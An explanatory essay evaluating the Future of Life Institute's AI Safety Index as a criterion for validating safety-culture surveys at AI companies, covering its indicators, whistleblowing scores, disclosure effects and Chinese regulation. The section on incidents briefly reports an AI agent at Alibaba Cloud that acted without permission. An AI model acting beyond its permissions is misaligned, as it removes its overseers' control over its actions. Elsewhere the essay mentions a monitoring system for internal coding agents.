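# The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a criterion for measuring safety culture at AI companies

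## What the index is and what a criterion has to do

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes it, and a panel of outside experts gives the grades on the American school scale, from A+ to F. Each company receives a grade in six domains, currently named Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. Its overall grade is the average of these six. The first edition came out in December 2024 and the fourth in July 2026.

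The index may also be useful to people who want to measure safety culture inside AI companies. Safety culture is, roughly, how much weight the people in an organisation give to safety in their daily work, and the usual way to measure it is to ask them. Staff can give flattering or mistaken answers, so whoever designs the questions needs an outside standard, called a criterion, to compare the answers with. The index is an obvious candidate because it covers most of the leading developers, appears about twice a year and is free to read. Whether it is a good criterion depends partly on what the institute built it for.

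### The institute and its purpose

The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chiefly AI. It was founded in 2014 and had more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe when the first edition of the index came out, according to the press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024). The institute also campaigns, and its best-known action, according to Time magazine, was a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in large-scale AI training and drew 30,000 signatures. When the second edition of the index came out, the institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, called for legally binding safety standards (quoted in Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). The panel decides the grades, but the institute selects the panel, chooses the topics and gathers the evidence.

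The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a short summary of the first edition, lists the original aims as increasing transparency, improving safety practices, identifying areas for improvement, and helping the public tell real safety measures from "empty claims". Seven months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the full report of the Summer 2025 edition, stated more precisely that the institute wants to make risk management "more visible and comparable" and so strengthen the incentives for responsible development.

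A bad grade has no legal consequences, but it can hurt a company's reputation because journalists, customers, job applicants and rivals can see it. Tegmark describes this aim gently, telling IEEE Spectrum that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody." A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, reproduces the article. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on the first panel, hoped the index would encourage competitors to behave more responsibly.

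An index can be useful for changing companies' conduct without being as useful for measuring it. The Summer 2025 report has a section on how each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", which advises four of the seven companies to publish their full whistleblowing policies. This advice is sensible if the goal is better policies, but it can make the scores a less reliable measure because companies know in advance what will raise them. According to Hardin, OpenAI had just overtaken Google DeepMind partly by posting such a policy and by sharing information for the index. A company that publishes a policy may well have changed how its people work, but its grade can rise even if it hasn't.

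### The four editions

The table's Winter 2025 figures come from that edition's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and its Summer 2026 figures come from the full report, *AI Safety Index* (2026). An indicator is a single topic on which the institute collects evidence about every company, such as whether the company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. Panellists grade whole domains rather than individual indicators.

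| Edition | Published | Close of evidence | Companies | Indicators | Panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2024 | no date in the summary | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| Winter 2025 | December 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | July 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

In the first edition, the institute graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which is listed as Zhipu AI in the first two editions. It has since added one company per edition, first DeepSeek, then Alibaba Cloud (both Chinese) and then the French company Mistral, and has dropped none. It has given thirty overall grades so far, four to each of the original six companies and six in total to the three added later.

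The indicators changed most between the first and second editions, when the institute revised the set and the total fell by nine. They have changed less since then. The Summer 2026 edition has 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and two new ones, on major safety incidents and on military use. The panel has changed more gradually, and David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have sat on all four panels.

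The date when evidence collection ended matters more than the publication date when comparing the index with a staff survey. The Winter 2025 grades were published in December, but evidence collection ended on 8 November, before Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Staff surveyed in December would have had those launches fresh in mind, while the panel would have had no evidence about them.

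### What a safety culture survey asks

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry, where it spread after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the standard definition. It can be paraphrased as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve, ahead of everything else. A rulebook is evidence about the organisation, but it is poor evidence of what a tired operator does when the rules are inconvenient.

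A safety culture survey is a questionnaire that an organisation's own staff answer, usually anonymously. One of the most widely used is the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, which the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality first released in 2004. Staff mark on a five-point scale how far they agree with short statements, such as that people in the unit speak up when they see something that could harm a patient, or that the actions of hospital management show patient safety to be a top priority. Some statements are negative, such as that colleagues hold mistakes against them, and agreeing with these lowers the score. The hospital then works out the share of favourable answers for each group of related statements and compares the results between wards or with other hospitals.

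A version for an AI company might ask engineers whether their manager would back them if they asked to delay a release because of a worrying test result. The question is worth asking because people outside the company can't observe this directly, but that also makes the answers hard to check.

### Why the designers need an outside standard

The first thing designers usually check is internal consistency, that is, whether people who answer one question favourably tend to answer the others favourably too. The common statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions whose answers correlate with each other at *r* on average, its standardised form is

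α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87, well above the 0.7 that many researchers treat as a minimum. But the formula doesn't take into account what the questions are about. Ten questions on how much people like their employer would also reach 0.87 if they were equally correlated, so a survey meant to measure safety culture could instead measure morale, loyalty, or fear that the boss will find out who said what. Loyalty is a plausible concern at a company whose staff own valuable shares. Adding more questions of the same kind would raise alpha without exposing the problem.

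To check that a survey measures safety culture, its designers look for something outside the survey that should correlate with safety culture. Accidents are the natural choice. Factories can count injuries and hospitals can count infections, each across many similar units. But there are only a few leading AI developers and few severe AI accidents, and there are no recorded cases of the outcome many safety researchers fear most, a permanent loss of control over an advanced system.

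Smaller-scale harms do occur. In its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots, but it also warns that many real-world harms are hard to "quantify, attribute, or compare consistently across companies". A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably attract more lawsuits than one with few users, even if the staff behind the smaller one are more careless. It is therefore reasonable to use ratings by experts who have looked at each company's practices, but those ratings also need to be checked.

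### What can go wrong with a criterion

*Criterion validity is* the degree to which an instrument's scores agree with the criterion, usually expressed as a correlation. Researchers can measure the criterion when they administer the instrument, or later, to test whether the scores predict it. A driving theory test has criterion validity if people who do well on it go on to have fewer crashes.

*Criterion deficiency* is the part of what you want to measure that the criterion leaves out. If you judge a restaurant only by the cleanliness of its kitchen, you miss the taste of the food. The institute concedes such a deficiency in its Summer 2026 report, writing that its focus on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

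*Criterion contamination* occurs when something unrelated to the thing of interest affects the criterion. A waiter's tips, for example, depend on menu prices as well as on service. Disclosure is the most obvious possible source of contamination in the index, since the institute says it finds it difficult to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely reveals little about them. Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing also seem remote from an engineer's daily work: whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Contamination can also come from a source that the criterion shares with the instrument. If a waiter wrote his own appraisal and also filled in the customers' comment cards, the two would agree however good or bad his service was.

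*Reliability* means that repeating a measurement gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later is unreliable, whatever the person on it actually weighs. For a panel, the relevant kind is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different raters give the same company the same grade.

Poor reliability in a criterion pulls its correlation with a survey towards zero, and deficiency usually does too, so a good survey can look poor when compared with a bad criterion. Contamination from a source that the survey and the criterion share raises the correlation and can make a poor survey look good. A low correlation between staff answers and index grades would therefore not show whether the survey or the index was at fault, and a high one would not be enough to show that the survey was good.

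### Five conditions for a usable criterion

For the index to serve as a criterion for a safety culture survey, it would have to meet five conditions.

1. **Relevance.** The grades must depend to a fair extent on the values and habits that the survey asks about. A small policy team can write an excellent safety framework that the engineers down the hall have never opened, and a grade that rests mainly on the framework would then be accurate about the document and wrong about the culture.

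2. **Reliability.** Panellists who read the same evidence must arrive at roughly the same grade. A company's grade should also not move between editions merely because the institute changed its indicators or brought in a new panellist.

3. **Independence from the instrument.** The panel must not see the survey results before it grades, and the same people should not supply the evidence for both. This is harder than it sounds. The panel works largely from public material, so a company that published a flattering staff survey would be adding to the evidence for the next edition, and some of the later agreement between survey and grade would be circular.

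4. **Comparability across companies.** A C at one company must mean about the same as a C at another. That is difficult when the evidence differs so much: Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questions for the Summer 2026 edition. The institute itself noted in 2025 that it scores companies on norms, such as self-governance and information-sharing, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The boundaries of a company matter as well. The grade for Google DeepMind partly reflects what its parent Google does in public policy, whereas a staff survey might reach only the people in the lab.

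5. **Enough spread and enough cases.** If every company got a D, no survey could correlate with the grades, however good it was. The grades do spread, from F to C+ in the latest edition, but the number of companies is small and the institute cannot do much about it, because it grades developers at or near the frontier and there are not many. In Summer 2025 it left out Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build artificial general intelligence, because it had not yet released a frontier model. Further editions help less than one might hope. A company's grade in July has a lot in common with its grade the December before, so thirty overall grades from nine companies carry much less information than thirty grades from thirty companies would.

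## What the indicators measure and how much of it is safety culture

The grades are relevant to a safety culture survey only if the panel's evidence covers roughly the same topics as the survey questions. In Summer 2026 the panel had evidence on 37 indicators. Most of them concern matters that a company's engineers don't decide and may seldom think about, such as whether the company signed an international pledge or what position it took on a state bill. A few are much closer to daily work, and most of those are in the Governance & Accountability domain.

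### The six domains

The Risk Assessment domain has six indicators of how thoroughly a company tests its newest models for danger. Three cover the company's own tests: whether it checks for capabilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, how hard it tries to bring those capabilities out, and whether it runs controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. The other three cover outsiders who review the company's evaluations, test the model before release or earn a reward for finding flaws. The Future of Life Institute says the domain focuses on implemented assessments rather than stated commitments, so it mostly measures conduct. Some of that conduct probably reflects culture. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which reveals something about its priorities. But testing also takes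 money and specialists, and a rich company with an ordinary culture can do a lot of it.

The nine indicators under Current Harms mainly measure outcomes. Four are benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that show, for instance, how often a model goes along with a harmful request. Three cover product safeguards: whether customers can remove the safety training by training the model further, whether the company marks AI-generated output, and how it treats users' data. The last two cover major safety incidents and military use. A good safety culture ought to improve outcomes eventually, but benchmark scores also depend heavily on training methods. Alibaba Cloud got a C- for Current Harms, where a panellist called its benchmark results "stronger than expected", but an F for Risk Assessment.

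Safety Frameworks covers the published policies in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they will watch for and what they will do if a model reaches them. The institute takes the four indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates these documents. They follow the steps of risk management (identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process). Four of the nine companies have no framework of their own, so for them the panel had only general pledges they had signed, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

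Existential Safety, which also has four indicators, covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. One indicator lists safety research published from 2023 to May 2026, with 46 items for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud and none for the other four companies. A research group can publish a lot without changing how the product teams work. The indicator on internal monitoring covers the monitoring of AI systems rather than company culture. OpenAI, for example, has a system that reviews what its internal coding agents do and alerts the company to suspicious actions.

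Governance & Accountability has four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing. The legal structure matters because it can give someone other than the shareholders a say in the company's decisions. At Anthropic, an independent trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a growing share of the board. Google DeepMind and Meta have no comparable arrangement.

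Information Sharing, the largest domain with ten indicators, is about disclosure and politics. Two indicators concern technical documents: the standing instructions a company gives its model and its description of how the model should behave. Five concern voluntary commitments, including whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. The remaining three cover reporting serious incidents to governments, leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk, and lobbying on AI laws. One of the five commitments, the statement against developing superintelligence, involves ordinary staff. According to the institute, six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI signed it; none of those companies' leaders did, but Z.ai's chief executive did. These few signatures show that some employees hold a particular political view, but they are very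 weak evidence about how their colleagues treat a worrying test result.

The index's six domains have had the same names since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The institute's Winter 2025 indicator list already included all three whistleblowing indicators and Risk Governance. The two indicators added since then are both in Current Harms, and they widened that domain beyond benchmarks and product safeguards. Neither is about the company's own staff, so the part of the index closest to safety culture has not grown.

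### Five dimensions of safety culture

Safety culture surveys differ between industries, but most cover the five dimensions in the table. The statements are examples of what a survey for an AI company might contain.

| Dimension | Possible survey statement | Nearest indicators | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | My manager would back a delay over a safety concern. | Company Structure & Mandate; Risk Governance; Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement | What managers do when safety conflicts with a deadline |
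| Freedom to speak up | People here say so when a test result worries them. | The three whistleblowing indicators | Everyday disagreements that never become formal reports |
| Learning from incidents | When something goes wrong, we change how we work. | Major Safety Incidents & Response; Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | Small internal mistakes and what teams did about them |
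| Resources for safety | We have enough time to test properly. | None | Staff, computing power and time set aside for safety |
| Staff involvement | Engineers help to write the safety rules they follow. | None | Whether anyone consults staff |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary guidelines for complying with the AI Act, also lists examples of a healthy risk culture. They include leaders who make safety a priority, staff who can challenge decisions, working channels for internal reports, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The Future of Life Institute included these examples as background in the panel's evidence, but the index has no indicator on incentives, such as whether a bonus depends on shipping a model on time.

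The panel's evidence of management commitment is mostly what leaders say in public and what powers they have given to others. The institute found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI the leaders' reassuring messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". At Anthropic, the chief executive's warnings about catastrophic risk have become sharper, but the company has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. An employee who attended the leaders' meetings would know much more than the panel about how seriously they meant their statements and commitments.

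The two indicators on incidents mainly cover harm that became public. Panellists could see that Alibaba Cloud had an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission, and one credited the company with having "properly addressed" it. The indicator on incident reporting includes near misses, but it measures whether the company shares them with governments and other developers. Learning inside a company is usually less visible. Suppose an engineer notices that a safety test has been running on the wrong version of a model. Her team might fix the test and change the procedure that let the mistake through, or fix the test and tell nobody. A survey could show which of these happened, but the panel would probably never hear of either.

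The index has no indicator for resources or staff involvement, though the grading sheets (the evidence tables that the institute gives the panel) contain scattered facts about both. Z.ai reported that its safety centre has more than ten technical staff, but it is hard to tell whether that is a lot without knowing the size of its whole technical workforce. In its framework, Meta promises its director of alignment and risk enough people, money and computing power for the job. As for involvement, Anthropic shares unredacted versions of its safety roadmaps with all full-time employees, and OpenAI lets staff read summaries of its internal safety group's findings. Both practices inform staff rather than consult them.

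### Whistleblowing policies on paper

Three of the 37 indicators concern whistleblowing, meaning employees reporting safety problems or misconduct. One measures how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, and another measures how good the policy is. To judge its quality, the institute's staff score 29 items from 0 to 10, such as whether the policy covers former employees and whether people can report anonymously. They took most items from international standards and added four on AI, including protection for employees who report that the company has broken its own safety framework. The items are in five groups, and the quality score is the average of the five group averages.

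The 2025 scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column shows the grade for the whole Governance & Accountability domain.

| Company | Policy score, July 2025 | Policy score, Summer 2026 | Governance grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 5.4 | C |
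| Meta | 2.4 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not included | 0.5 | D- |
| Mistral | not included | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | F |

Google DeepMind's score more than tripled in a year, although the company still has no public whistleblowing policy. The company had described its policy in the institute's questionnaire, and the institute gives 0 for any item it has no information on. Some of the increase may come from better rules, but the scores can't show how much.

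The companies' scores differ least on the items that would reveal most about culture. One item is whether the company regularly measures how well its reporting system works, including how many people suffer retaliation and how satisfied people are with the process. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 7 on this item and the other six companies scored 0. In Summer 2026, all nine companies scored 0. Another item is whether the company watches for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation ends. No company scored above 0 on it in either year.

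Whistleblowing also differs from ordinary speaking up. An employee who files a formal report has often tried something easier first, such as telling her manager. If managers listen, employees may rarely use the formal channel. A safety culture survey mostly covers these earlier conversations, whereas a whistleblowing policy mostly covers what happens if they go badly.

### Reporting culture

The index's third whistleblowing indicator, Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record, resembles a safety culture survey more closely than any other indicator does. The Future of Life Institute defines it as whether a company fosters a climate in which employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and can expect the company to deal with them. The indicator draws on documented whistleblowing cases, agreements that restrict what employees may say, leaders' reactions to dissent, outside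 evidence on whether staff feel safe speaking up, leaks, and safety-related resignations.

Under the institute's notes on best practice, a good company would have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The institute is interested here in much the same thing as a survey designer. But none of the nine company entries in the Summer 2026 edition contains a survey result, so the panel had to judge the climate from other evidence.

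That evidence is thin and uneven. There were no public reports for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers concluded that there was "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation either. The lack of reports could mean that employees had no complaints or that they were afraid to make them.

The larger companies did have cases, but many had little to do with AI safety. The entry for Google DeepMind contains three recent ones. In the first, Google disputes an AI engineer's claim that it dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. The other two concern a Google sales employee in Britain, whose claims a judge dismissed, and a former Google Cloud director who had complained about his supervisor's drinking. The main case for Alibaba Cloud is from 2021, when its parent company dismissed an employee who had publicly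 accused her manager of sexual assault. These cases have some relevance, because a company that punishes people for reporting a sexual assault may well punish them for reporting a dangerous model too. But they come from other departments, and a huge corporation will have more employment disputes than a small AI developer even if it treats people equally well.

OpenAI's entry is more relevant to safety culture. The company fired an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. It gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Earlier editions recorded resignations over safety and a public dispute about agreements that kept former employees from criticising the company. Anthropic's entry is mostly favourable. The company renounced such agreements in July 2024, and the institute found no reports of retaliation since the Summer 2025 edition.

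### Meta's policy and Meta's conduct

Meta's case shows why the institute looks at conduct as well as policy. Its whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 in Summer 2026, about a point below the best. It received full marks for confidentiality, its list of prohibited forms of retaliation, and protecting the people who handle reports. Meta was also developing rules that would let employees report the company's violations of its own AI safety framework, anonymously if they chose.

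In the same period, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who had written a memoir called *Careless People*. After Meta took the matter to arbitration, an emergency ruling prohibited her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer said that he couldn't promote the book either.

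The panel gave Meta a D+ for Governance & Accountability. The Future of Life Institute called the policy scores "reasonable" but wrote that the agreement and "other suppression of dissent" undermined them, and it advised Meta to "align culture with policy". In this case the panel gave more weight to the company's behaviour than to its written policies, as a survey designer would want.

The policy analysis did contain a warning, but it had very little effect on the score. One of the 29 items is whether the policy states that non-disparagement agreements can't prevent employees from reporting safety problems. Meta scored 0 on it in both 2025 and 2026. A 10 would have raised its overall policy score only from 4.7 to 5.0.

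Even so, the case is weaker evidence about AI safety culture than it might appear. Wynn-Williams worked in public policy, and the dispute is about a memoir. An engineer on Meta's AI team might read about the $50,000 penalty and keep her own concerns to herself. Or she might see it as a quarrel between the company and a former executive, and still tell her manager about a bad test result. A staff survey could show which reaction is more common.

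It is also hard to know how much of the D+ comes from this case. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had policy scores within 0.3 points of each other, but their governance grades ranged from C- to B, so something other than policy quality must have mattered a lot. It could be how they treat employees, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual legal structures that the panel may have rewarded. Meta is an ordinary for-profit company and could also have lost marks for that.

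### Risk Governance and its entry on culture

The other indicator explicitly linked to culture is Risk Governance, in the Safety Frameworks domain. The Future of Life Institute uses it to assess whether companies have clear risk ownership, independent oversight, a "safety-oriented culture" and open disclosure of how they manage risk. The fifth of the indicator's six evidence topics is called Culture.

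Most of the material under that heading is again about reporting channels. Anthropic employees who report that the company has broken its framework can choose who receives the report, and one option is an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the framework. xAI's framework allows staff to contact government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't cover internal reporting. The entries for several companies also list their safety teams. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are marked "not applicable" because they have no framework, though presumably a company without a framework still has a culture.

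This topic provides useful information about rules and organisation charts, but no evidence of what employees believe or do. It also overlaps with the whistleblowing indicators, so a company that improves its reporting policy can raise its scores in both Safety Frameworks and Governance & Accountability without changing how its managers react to bad news.

The panel and the institute sometimes use the word "culture" more broadly than this. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to "foster a culture that takes frontier-level risks more seriously", for example by being more cautious about releasing model weights, which lets anyone run the model. Senior management makes that decision, and it may reflect the attitudes of the whole company or only those of the few people who made it.

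### How much of the overall score is about culture

A rough calculation helps to show how little these indicators can contribute. Each domain makes up one sixth of the overall score. If the indicators within a domain counted equally, an indicator in a domain with *n* indicators would have a weight of

1/6 × 1/*n*

Reporting Culture is one of four indicators in its domain, so its weight would be 1/24, or about 4%. The three whistleblowing indicators together would have a weight of 3/24, or 12.5%. The five voluntary commitments under Information Sharing would together have a weight of 5/60, or about 8%, twice that of Reporting Culture.

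A broader count could also include legal structure, Risk Governance, the two indicators on incidents and the one on leaders' public statements, which would bring the total to about 26%. A stricter count could include only Reporting Culture and the Culture topic within Risk Governance, which is a sixth of 1/24, for a total of just under 5%.

If a company's staff lost all fear of speaking up and its grade for Reporting Culture rose from an F to an A, its overall score would rise by about 0.17 points (4/24, with equal weights) on a scale where an A is 4.0. In Summer 2026, OpenAI was 0.38 points behind Anthropic and 0.27 ahead of Google DeepMind. Even a change this large at any one of the three would not have altered their order.

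The percentages are only an illustration, because the panel doesn't use equal weights or any other fixed weights. But even if every panellist based the entire governance grade on Reporting Culture, it would make up no more than a sixth of the overall score. A survey designer would therefore do better to compare the survey with the Governance & Accountability grade than with the overall grade. Under equal weights, Reporting Culture would make up a quarter of the governance grade and the three whistleblowing indicators would make up the rest.

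The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture, which is consistent with these small percentages. It says it designed the indicators around areas where it could find meaningful differences between companies. For example, it leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

The index probably undervalues some companies' culture more than others', which matters for a comparison with a survey because a uniform error would lower every score without changing the correlation. For example, the index would underrate a small developer with careful engineers but hardly any written policies, and overrate a large corporation whose teams ignore its thick compliance manual.

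### Policies as products of culture

There is still a good argument that the index captures more of safety culture than the percentages suggest. Companies are more likely to adopt safety policies where people already care about safety, because somebody has to think that a reporting channel is worth having and persuade colleagues to fund it, and senior people have to accept rules that may later embarrass them. The policies may also influence the culture, because an employee who knows that she can report a problem anonymously has less to fear. On this view, the index and a survey both measure safety culture, one through policies and the other through employees' answers. Companies with better policies should then tend to have better survey results, even though the index and the survey have few topics in common.

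The argument is most convincing when a policy requires a company to give something up. OpenAI's framework lets a board committee reverse management's decisions about releasing a model, and Anthropic gave up a legal tool for silencing former employees. Leaders who didn't care about safety would have had little reason to do either, except perhaps to look good.

Publishing a policy takes much less work, but a refusal to publish may still be informative. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument on the grounds that whistleblowing policies contain procedures and legal guarantees rather than trade secrets, so publishing them should take little work, and if it takes a lot, the policies probably needed improving. That is plausible, though a cautious legal department could also keep a good policy private.

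The panel's own findings count against the argument that policies are a reliable product of culture. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing track record was inconsistent with the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. If the argument were right, such mismatches should be rare, but they occur at four of the nine companies, including three of the four with the best policies. The panel noticed the mismatches and could account for them in the governance grade, but that doesn't help much with domains such as Safety Frameworks, where the evidence is mainly the documents themselves.

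New laws are likely to weaken the link further. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to the person who made a report. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. These rules may well make it safer to speak up, but a channel required by law is poor evidence that a company's leaders wanted one. As more developers have to comply, their policies will probably become more alike even if their cultures don't.

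## The documents and company answers behind the grades

The panel's evidence comes from public documents and a questionnaire that the institute sends to the companies. Most of it originates with the companies, so they have considerable control over what the panel reads. Staff who answer an anonymous survey can describe things their employer has never published. The results of even an accurate survey would therefore sometimes differ from the grades.

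### Desk research

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the evidence consists mainly of documents that companies have released. These include system cards (technical reports on a new model's abilities and testing), research papers, policies, blog posts, and leaders' interviews or testimony to lawmakers. The institute's staff add benchmark results, news reports and assessments by research organisations. They use the same search procedure for every company and prefer a company's own documents to second-hand reports.

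This preference helps with accuracy, because a journalist may garble a test that the company describes exactly. But companies seldom publish what embarrasses them, and the institute relies on investigative journalists for some of this information. OpenAI, for instance, published its whistleblowing policy only after the press had revealed restrictive clauses about criticising the company. Journalists don't cover all developers equally, though, and an English-speaking researcher might never hear of a quarrel at Z.ai that would make headlines around the world if it happened at OpenAI.

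Three outside groups contributed to the Summer 2026 evidence. SaferAI shared the evidence behind its own ratings but left the grading to the panel. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked the companies' safety research until September 2025. The institute added later publications, as well as companies the project didn't cover. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people in AI who want to report risks, helped research whistleblowing policies.

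Staff collected this material from 14 May to 27 November 2024 for the first edition, and from 24 March to 24 June 2025 for the Summer 2025 edition. A grade therefore reflects a longer period than a two-week staff survey does, and some of the documents are much older than the edition.

### Claims that the institute can't check

The institute says it can't independently verify individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. In the first edition, for example, Z.ai reported in the questionnaire that it used watermarks on AI-generated output, but the institute noted that the company didn't seem to document this on its website. Panellists had little evidence beyond the company's own answer.

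Missing information is a bigger problem than false information. Suppose a company finds a worrying result in a biological-weapons test, delays the model by a month to fix it, and tells nobody outside the company. Its engineers would remember the delay as proof that management takes safety seriously, but the panel would see no published test.

The press release for the Winter 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributed the gap between the top three companies and the rest partly to "limited disclosure", along with weak evidence of systematic safety processes and uneven testing. The grades don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

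### Two companies with the same culture

A hypothetical case illustrates how much disclosure could affect a company's grade. Two AI developers, Alder and Birch, have equally careful engineers, the same tests and the same internal rules. Their models do equally well on safety benchmarks, which outsiders run, and both companies have signed the usual international pledges. Alder publishes its test results, safety framework, research and whistleblowing policy, and it answers the institute's questionnaire. Birch keeps its own versions of these documents private and does not answer the questionnaire.

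The grades in the table are invented, but they resemble those the panel gave in Summer 2026 to companies with a lot of public material and to companies with little.

| Domain | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ (2.3) | F (0) |
| Current Harms | C (2.0) | C (2.0) |
| Safety Frameworks | C (2.0) | D- (0.7) |
| Existential Safety | D+ (1.3) | F (0) |
| Governance & Accountability | C (2.0) | F (0) |
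| Information Sharing | B- (2.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Average | 2.05 | 0.57 |

Alder gets a C overall and Birch an F. The gap of about 1.5 points is slightly larger than the actual gap between OpenAI and Z.ai in Summer 2026. An accurate staff survey would score Alder and Birch the same, and its designers might then wrongly conclude that it had missed a big difference.

Disclosure is partly a sign of culture, since managers who are willing to show outsiders a bad test result are probably also willing to hear about one from their own staff. But a company may also publish little because it has few people to write reports, because its lawyers are nervous or because it fears helping competitors. And some companies may publish a lot for the sake of their image. The panel criticized companies for using risk assessments to present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences in the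 largest risks are marginal.

Disclosure can also attract criticism. OpenAI told the institute that outside tests came after broad internal use, and that it had no written policy of notifying authorities when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess internal risks earlier and commit to notifying authorities. Companies that skipped these questions received no such advice. The disclosures can't have hurt OpenAI's grade much, though, because the company still led the Risk Assessment domain.

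### When there is nothing to read

Panellists had to decide how to treat missing evidence when they graded DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on governance. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. These readings can lead to very different grades. If three of five panellists gave an F for lack of evidence and the other two gave a C because they had seen no bad news, the average would be 0.8, a D-.

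All three companies got an F, so few panellists can have given them much credit for having no reported cases. Alibaba Cloud got a D- even though its evidence included a case of retaliation. The difference between an F and a D- is small and may have other causes.

A low grade for silence is reasonable in Information Sharing, which covers disclosure, but harder to justify as a judgement of how managers treat their staff. A survey would be especially useful at companies that stay silent, because employees can say whether they feel safe raising concerns even if no dispute has become public.

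### Chinese companies and Chinese law

Companies' reasons for publishing policies also differ by country. American developers often write their own voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese developers more often follow state rules and standards. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute only warned readers that China's existing regulation leaves less need for self-governance. The web page for the next edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), included an explanation of the Chinese regulatory context, and the institute kept such an explanation in the panel's evidence for Summer 2026.

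The index's overview of Chinese AI rules covers several kinds. National laws and ministry regulations are binding, and a company that breaks them risks fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or removal from app stores. Local regulations mostly promote the industry, so a company that ignores them mainly risks losing subsidies. Technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Drafts and policy speeches have no legal force, though companies often adapt to them early. The grading sheet for each domain also summarises the Chinese rules on its topic.

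The institute lets the panellists decide how much all this should count. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow government drafts and standards. It also found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the risks of the most advanced AI. Panellists therefore had no legal requirement that could make up for the missing tests in Risk Assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F.

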